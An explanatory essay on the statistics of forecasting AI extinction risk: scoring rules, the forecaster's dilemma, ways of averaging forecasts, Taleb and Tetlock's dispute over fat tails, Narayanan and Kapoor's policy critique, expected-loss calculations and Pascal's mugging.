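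In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

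Those figures apply when the two people answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the 1% of questions where the true chance is below 1%, which removes most of the noise. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions under either rule, which is far fewer than a trillion but still far more than the 172 in the 2022 tournament.

Asking more questions can't solve the problem for extinction. Only survivors can work out the scores, so the only penalty they can ever impose on a forecast probability f is the one for an event that didn't happen, f² or −ln(1 − f). Both are smallest when f is zero, so rules that reward honesty on every other question reward forecasters here for reporting zero, whatever they believe. Bets have the same defect, because nobody can collect on extinction.

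### The forecaster's dilemma

Public debate has the opposite bias, because people mostly examine forecasts after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of warning. The scientists were eventually acquitted.

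If people check forecasts only after disasters, the best strategy is always to predict disaster, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the *forecaster's dilemma*. Suppose ten years in a century have a financial crisis, and nobody can predict which ones. An honest forecaster gives each year a 10% chance of a crisis, and an alarmist gives each year 90%. Over the ten crisis years alone, the honest forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.81 and the alarmist has 0.01, where lower is better. Over all hundred years, the honest forecaster averages 0.09 and the alarmist 0.73.

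Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 10,000 numerical outcomes. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance. An "extremist" had the same information but added 2.5 to every forecast. The average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, though, the extremist looked better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with 1.35.

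The remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said, not by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why with supermarket sales. The forecasts for products that sold nothing on a given day were all too high, because nobody can forecast fewer than zero sales. This would be true even of a perfect forecaster. If someone gave a 10% chance of a crisis in each of fifty years, we can check whether about five of those years had one.

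Another remedy is to have forecasters give a probability for every level of severity, then score all the years, including the quiet ones, but give the most severe levels more weight. Lerch and colleagues note that such weighted rules can still be proper. Both remedies require a long series of similar forecasts, which exists for recessions and storms but not for human extinction.

### Scoring people without waiting for the answer

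One substitute is *reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed before the tournament. They would assign highly accurate forecasters at random to separate teams and reward each team for predicting the other's median forecast. Forecasters would then get their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. If the teams can't communicate, the best way to predict another careful team's forecast may be to think carefully about the question. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, such as forecasting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

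But two teams that share a mistake can predict each other perfectly. Karger and colleagues admit that agreement may reflect shared misconceptions, and that the method fails if forecasters can take shortcuts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament has since created such a shortcut by making its medians public. A team can now predict another team's answer by starting from the old figure and adjusting it slightly. Future estimates might then converge even if no one has learned anything about the risk.

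The other substitute is to ask about nearer events that would change people's minds about the distant one. Karger and colleagues measure how useful such an indicator is with an *evidence ratio*:

difference between the average forecasts with and without the indicator / average spread of forecasts in the two cases

In an invented example, forecasters give a 45% chance of annual world economic growth above 15% by 2045 if AI does well on a test of software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If individual forecasts typically vary by 10 percentage points in each case, the ratio of the gap between the two forecasts to that variation is 35/10, or 3.5. The forecasters would give such growth a 15% chance whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, so the ratio for that question is zero.

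A high ratio shows that forecasters believe the indicator matters, but they could be wrong, and nobody can check its link to extinction by observing an extinction. The tournament and its follow-up project also gave little reason for optimism about this method.

### Choosing an average

If we can't tell who is most accurate, we can combine everyone's forecasts, but then the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose five people put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%:

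| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2% |
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.86% |

For the last method, we convert each probability to odds, multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and convert back.

The mean is right if the five forecasts come from five theories of the world and each theory has a 1 in 5 chance of being correct. The probability of extinction is then the sum of 1/5 × 0.01%, 1/5 × 0.1% and so on. But the highest forecasts dominate the mean. If the most worried person moves from 30% to 90%, the mean rises to 20%, while the median stays at 1% and the geometric mean of odds rises only to 1.6%.

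The median avoids this problem, but it discards information, because it would still be 1% if the two highest forecasts were 1.1% or 99%.

The geometric mean of odds works well with Bayes' rule, which also multiplies odds. Suppose all five people see evidence that is ten times as likely if extinction is coming. With the geometric mean, they get 8% whether they update before or after combining their forecasts. With the ordinary mean, they get 29% if they update first and 47% if they combine first. However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely confident forecasts. If the least worried person's initial forecast drops from 0.01% to one in a billion, the geometric mean before the evidence falls tenfold, to 0.09%, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero.

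The geometric mean of odds also depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose one person gives extinction by AI 9% and extinction by a pandemic 1%, and another gives them 1% and 9%. Both put the total at 10%, but the geometric mean of odds is 3.1% for each cause, so the combined forecasts add up to only 6.1%. The arithmetic mean gives 5% for each cause and 10% in total.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that means mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. The essay puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and stresses that we more probably than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what probability to use. Imagine that we have a 90% chance of living in a world where the risk is 0.1%, and a 10% chance of living in one where it is 50%. We probably live in the safer world, and yet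 our probability of catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

So someone who is choosing a policy and regards each forecast as a theory that might be correct should use the mean, perhaps with less weight on forecasters who gave poor reasons. The other methods make more sense if the extreme forecasts are mostly careless answers, or if the forecasters have different evidence that should be combined.

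### Taleb against Tetlock

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, thinks a single probability is the wrong thing to forecast for many disasters, however we score or average it. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) is about *fat-tailed* quantities, such as deaths in wars and pandemics, where a few enormous events account for most of the total.

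*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who tells his boss that the market will probably go up. The boss is angry to discover that the trader has bet on it going down. The trader sees no contradiction, because a fall is unlikely but could be large enough to make the bet a good one.

In the same way, the probability that a disaster passes some threshold doesn't tell us how bad it will be. Under a power law with exponent α above 1, the average size of the events beyond a threshold K is

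K × α / (α − 1)

If death tolls follow a power law with exponent α, the average toll among disasters above any threshold is three times the threshold when α is 1.5, and eleven times when α is 1.1. There is therefore no typical disaster. Heights are different, because the average man over two metres is only slightly over two metres. Suppose two people agree on a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills at least a million. With an exponent of 1.5 they should expect 300,000 deaths from such pandemics, and with 1.1 they should expect 1.1 million. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo put the exponent for pandemics below 1, which makes the mathematical average infinite. The size of the world's population keeps the real average finite, but it still depends almost entirely on the rarest events.

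They conclude that policymakers should study the shape of the tail and take early precautions against dangers that can multiply and spread through a whole system. They call using superforecasting for such risks a "masquerade".

The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research programme that identified superforecasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the programme was not designed to measure extreme risks. It was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and its organisers chose events they thought had a 10–90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, its forecasts had average Brier scores 25–70% lower than those of competing groups. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect this advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, although nobody knows how quickly.

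They also argue that precaution requires probabilities. Taleb and his colleagues themselves say that some claims of risk are frivolous. Rejecting those claims means judging them too unlikely, even if nobody writes down a number. Without such judgements, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider.

In their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) add that a small error in a probability can mean a large error in the size of the event. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, halving the probability of passing a threshold corresponds to quadrupling the threshold. They also ask what difference it would make to a military planner if the chance of conflict in the South China Sea were 17% instead of 15%. Tetlock and colleagues had offered a more favourable example, in which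 an American president learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%.

Taleb is right that a threshold probability is a poor measure of expected harm when the harm can be of any size. This criticism applies to the tournament's catastrophe questions, which covered the death of a tenth of humanity or more, but much less to extinction. Taleb allows that some outcomes are binary, such as whether a patient survives, and extinction resembles these, at least if we count only the people alive at the time. His preferred method also needs a record of past events from which to estimate the tail. There is such a record for wars and pandemics but not for hostile superintelligences, so for AI, people using his approach would still have to rely on the tacit probabilities that Tetlock describes.

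### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they argue that nobody has justified the ones for extinction by AI well enough for a government to act on them. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to argue from similar past cases, but they think AI has none close enough. The second is to calculate from a reliable model, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such model exists for AI. The third is to appeal to the forecaster's record, which is weak evidence about such rare events. In their view, the published figures are guesses that look like measurements. They also think a democratic government owes people an explanation before it limits their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models.

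They suspect the guesses are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the infinite penalty for wrongly saying zero encourages anyone with a wide range of estimates to report the higher end.

This last point is weaker than it looks. Someone evenly torn between one in a million and 1% should report about 0.5% under a proper scoring rule. That is near the top of the range, but it is the mean of the two estimates, which is the correct probability for that person for the same reason as in the case of the two possible worlds.

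The Doom Debates podcast *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But a Bayesian can agree with most of their argument, because a credence can obey all the rules of probability and still rest on very little evidence. A commenter on their essay made a better objection, that the uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

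They answer the general charge of one-sidedness by saying that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't lower the risk, and someone who thinks developers are endangering other people without their consent might put the burden on the developers. The two authors still favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, and forecasts of nearer milestones such as AI's effects on jobs. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a case for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong.

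### Expected loss

A policy can only be good across a range of estimates if somebody has compared its costs and benefits at different points in the range. The usual method is to calculate an *expected loss*:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

The benefit of a policy is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of extinction this century, while a long halt to AI development costs $10 trillion and removes half. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the cost for each expected life saved is:

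| Risk of extinction without the policy | Safety programme | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,250 | $250,000 |
| 0.01% | $125,000 | $25 million |
| 1 in a million | $12.5 million | $2.5 billion |

When US government agencies assess regulations, they typically value a life saved at somewhat over $10 million. By that standard, the programme is clearly worthwhile if the risk is 1% or 0.01%, and close to the line at one in a million, so we hardly need to know the risk to decide on it. The halt is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.01%, so that decision depends on the estimate. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the halt would cost about $660,000 per life saved and still be worthwhile.

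These calculations leave out a lot, including the lives that AI might save through better medicine. They also assume that we know how much each policy would reduce the risk, which is often harder to estimate than the risk itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that the reduction is especially hard to estimate for AI, since companies already try to make their products controllable and nobody can say what would happen if they didn't.

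Karger and colleagues recommend comparing policies by the absolute amount of risk they remove. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 removes a hundred times as much risk as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000. By this measure, it is a mistake to dismiss a risk just because its probability is small, since it can still be a large part of the risk a government could usefully reduce.

### Pascal's mugging

Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, and some people count those lives as part of the loss, which makes it much larger than eight billion lives. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the result to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything we might give up in this life. In both cases, if the stakes are large enough, the probability hardly seems to matter.

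Yudkowsky described an extreme version in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks you for five dollars and says that, if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. You think that the chance he is telling the truth is one in 10²⁰. He says that he will kill 10³⁰ people. The expected loss from refusing is then

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰

or ten billion lives, so you ought to pay. If you lower your probability, he can name a larger number. Nor does a preference for simple hypotheses protect you, because some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. It takes only a few more words to turn 10³⁰ into 10 to the power of 10³⁰, and Solomonoff's prior would lower the probability far less than this raises the stakes.

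Acting on an estimated 1% or 0.1% chance of extinction is not Pascal's mugging. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are no more likely than that in a given year, and the table above justifies the safety programme without counting future generations. The label is fair when someone concedes that a danger has only a one in 10²⁰ chance of being real and then multiplies that chance by 10³⁰ future lives.

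The simplest way to resist the mugger is to ignore all probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. But we can divide almost any risk into pieces that fall below the cut-off. If extinction has a one in a million chance and could happen in ten thousand equally likely ways, each way has a chance of one in ten billion. Someone who ignored each of them would ignore the whole risk, which is the mistake of treating a class of outcomes as a single scenario. We can avoid this by applying the cut-off to the whole class, but then we have to decide which classes to use. Small risks also add up across people. If eight billion people each do something with a one in a billion chance of killing a stranger, about eight strangers will die.

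Another answer is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be (*bounded utility*). If nothing can be worse than the loss of 10¹² lives, the mugger's threat counts for at most 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹², or one hundred-millionth of a life, and five dollars is too much to pay. The extinction of eight billion people is well below the limit, so it keeps its full weight. But someone with this limit would rather save 10¹² people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving 10¹⁵. Once 10¹² people were doomed, they would also see no reason to save anyone else. A higher limit leads to the same problems with larger numbers.

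A third approach is to demand stronger evidence for larger claims. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior probability of being able to decide the fate of N people should be inversely proportional to N, because very few people can be in that position. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, perhaps two or three people out of three billion could have started a war that killed a large share of the rest. Under this prior, the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability falls as fast as the stakes rise.

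This approach can make us reject good evidence. Suppose 10³⁰ people really could live in the future, and people alive today will determine whether they do. The penalty would give this claim a starting probability of about one in 10³⁰. Even if we found evidence that multiplied the claim's odds by a trillion trillion, we would still give it only about a one in a million chance of being true.
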